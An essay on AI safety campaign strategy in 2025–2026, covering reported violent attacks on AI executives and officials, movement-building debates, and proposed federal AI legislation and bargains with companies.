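Most AI campaigners reject violence, and PauseAI forbids its members from doing anything illegal. But a few people have threatened or attacked those they blame. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat reportedly made by a senior member of the group Stop AI. Both groups issued statements condemning violence, according to Transformer.

In early April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had recently approved a data center in his district and had told a hostile public meeting that it would create 300 jobs. On April 10 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested the 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document with the names and home addresses of other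 AI executives. Two days later police arrested two more people for shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation. Neither had any known connection to the first suspect. Nobody was hurt at Altman's home.

The first suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack", and most safety advocates also condemned it, including some of Altman's harshest critics. Many commenters on Instagram and Reddit joked about the attack or praised it, and one asked where to donate to the bail fund. Those comments don't show how common these views are, because people who enjoyed the news were more likely to post about it.

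The attacks produced no visible backlash against the cause. The Annenberg panel, interviewed before and after April, became more favorable to regulation and more opposed to data centers in both parties. So much else happened in AI during those months that a small loss of support could have gone unnoticed. A national poll also doesn't measure whether local officials have become afraid to approve data centers or people have become afraid to run for office.

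Campaigners disagree about what caused the violence. *AI populism's warning shots* argues that some people who come to believe AI threatens their lives will act on that belief, especially if they hear inflammatory rhetoric. Transformer's article replies that decades of warnings about climate change led to little violence against oil executives, and that political organizing gives angry people something better to do. The cases don't settle the matter. The suspect in the firebombing had written about human extinction, but the note in Indianapolis was about data centers, so the violence did not come from one message.

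Campaigns can at least control what their own staff say. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him calling burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. Alinsky's advice to personalize the target is riskier now that an executive's home address can spread online in minutes. A campaign can criticize a chief executive's decisions without saying the executive must be stopped at any cost.

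### A movement, a cross-party cause or a bargain

Sherman and Alex McCoy, who in April led outreach to the left for the group Humans First, want a broad popular movement. McCoy argues that safety advocates will never match the industry's money, so they need allies with members and votes. He says people will turn up to protest about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, which he calls "symptoms" of unaccountable corporate power. Leicht fears that such a movement would stop campaigning on extinction risk as it took on other groups' complaints.

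The movement's advocates can fairly reply that a coalition could hardly make existential risk a lower public priority, since it ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic. But expert-led groups have already won state laws on catastrophic risk, and those gains could be lost. A movement that supported these groups would be much safer than one that replaced them.

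Other campaigners worry most that the cause will look left-wing. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, a former environmental campaigner, says AI must avoid the partisan fate of climate change "at all costs". Humans First shows how hard that is. In March 2026 it gathered Trump supporters and progressives in a New York church hall, but a month later it relaunched as a conservative group led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran, according to Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Leaders on the right can bring controversy too. Kremer helped to organize the January 6 rally in 2021, and when journalists asked about it at a data center protest that her group was co-hosting, the local organizer tried to steer them back to the data center, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

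Skeptics reply that AI will become partisan by 2028 whatever campaigners do, because American parties eventually divide over nearly everything voters care about. Those who don't want AI regulation to be seen as a left-wing cause can answer that a specific rule may win support from both parties even if AI in general becomes partisan. For example, 23 Republican senators voted to regulate tobacco when it was a prominent issue. Conservative and progressive groups can also back the same bill without sharing a leader or appearing together. *As the US Midterms Approach* (Sanders and Schneier 2026) argues that Trump's order against state AI laws sided with technology executives and so gave candidates of either party a chance to run against AI's harms.

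Another group of strategists would use popular anger as a threat and offer companies a narrow deal, in which companies get one national law instead of fifty and safety advocates get binding tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted such a deal. The bill would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

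The people whose anger drives a campaign can still reject the deal. When Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June, House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Some activists distrust bargaining altogether, pointing out that the industry fought even California's 2024 bill, which its supporters thought moderate.

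The tobacco settlement is the best answer to both objections. The companies signed because they expected to do worse in court, and the agreement did not need every activist's approval. State laws and data center bans could give AI companies a similar reason to negotiate, but a federal law that overrode both would remove that pressure. To prevent that, Congress could make the override of state laws lapse whenever the federal testing program stopped operating. If a president then refused to enforce the law, as Trump did with TikTok, the state laws would take effect again. States could make a similar bargain by allowing large new data centers only for companies that submit frontier models to independent tests, although companies would probably challenge that condition in court.

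The past cases most support a strategy that uses conflict to get companies to negotiate and expertise to write the rule, though a federal version would still have to get past Trump.

### Where the past cases stop helping

AI changes much faster than the earlier technologies. Germany's first nuclear phase-out law came 27 years after the occupation at Wyhl. If companies release a major new model every six months, they will release six while a federal law is written, passed and put into effect over three years. This speed favors rules that officials can revise often, like the NIH Guidelines. It also makes durability a less certain measure of success, because if the most dangerous period for AI turns out to be short, a rule that holds for three years at the right time could be more useful than one that lasts fifty.

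Frontier AI also has great military value. Germany could close its power reactors without weakening its army, and armies did not need cigarettes or GM soybeans to win wars. A model that answers customers' questions may also find flaws in an enemy's software, so the government that regulates it also wants to use it. Officials might then keep test results secret or exempt their own projects. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to be responsible for AI safety, "out in the open where the public can see it". Security agencies, however, would have their own reasons to take the tests seriously.

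Global competition strengthens the case against any rule that slows American companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September because "we will lose our edge to China". Austria could ban nuclear power regardless of what France did. Ozone is a closer parallel, and there governments solved the problem with a treaty that also restricted trade with countries outside it. Under an AI treaty, inspectors could find large data centers from their buildings and power lines, but they would need access to the computers to learn what was running on them. Until an AI treaty exists, a 30-day test is much easier to defend against Johnson's objection than a halt.

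CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) describes an unusual split in which AI chief executives called for a slowdown while Trump wanted acceleration. Johnson said the companies could do it themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should." But a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law. An executive could therefore sincerely want a legal limit and still refuse to slow down first.

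DuPont and Philip Morris also asked for rules that they expected to profit from. AI companies could gain from a federal law that overrides stricter state laws or costs smaller competitors more than it costs them. Whether or not the executives are sincere, campaigners can ask them to testify for a particular bill, preferably one that would have delayed one of their own recent models, and then find out what the companies' lobbyists are telling Congress about it.
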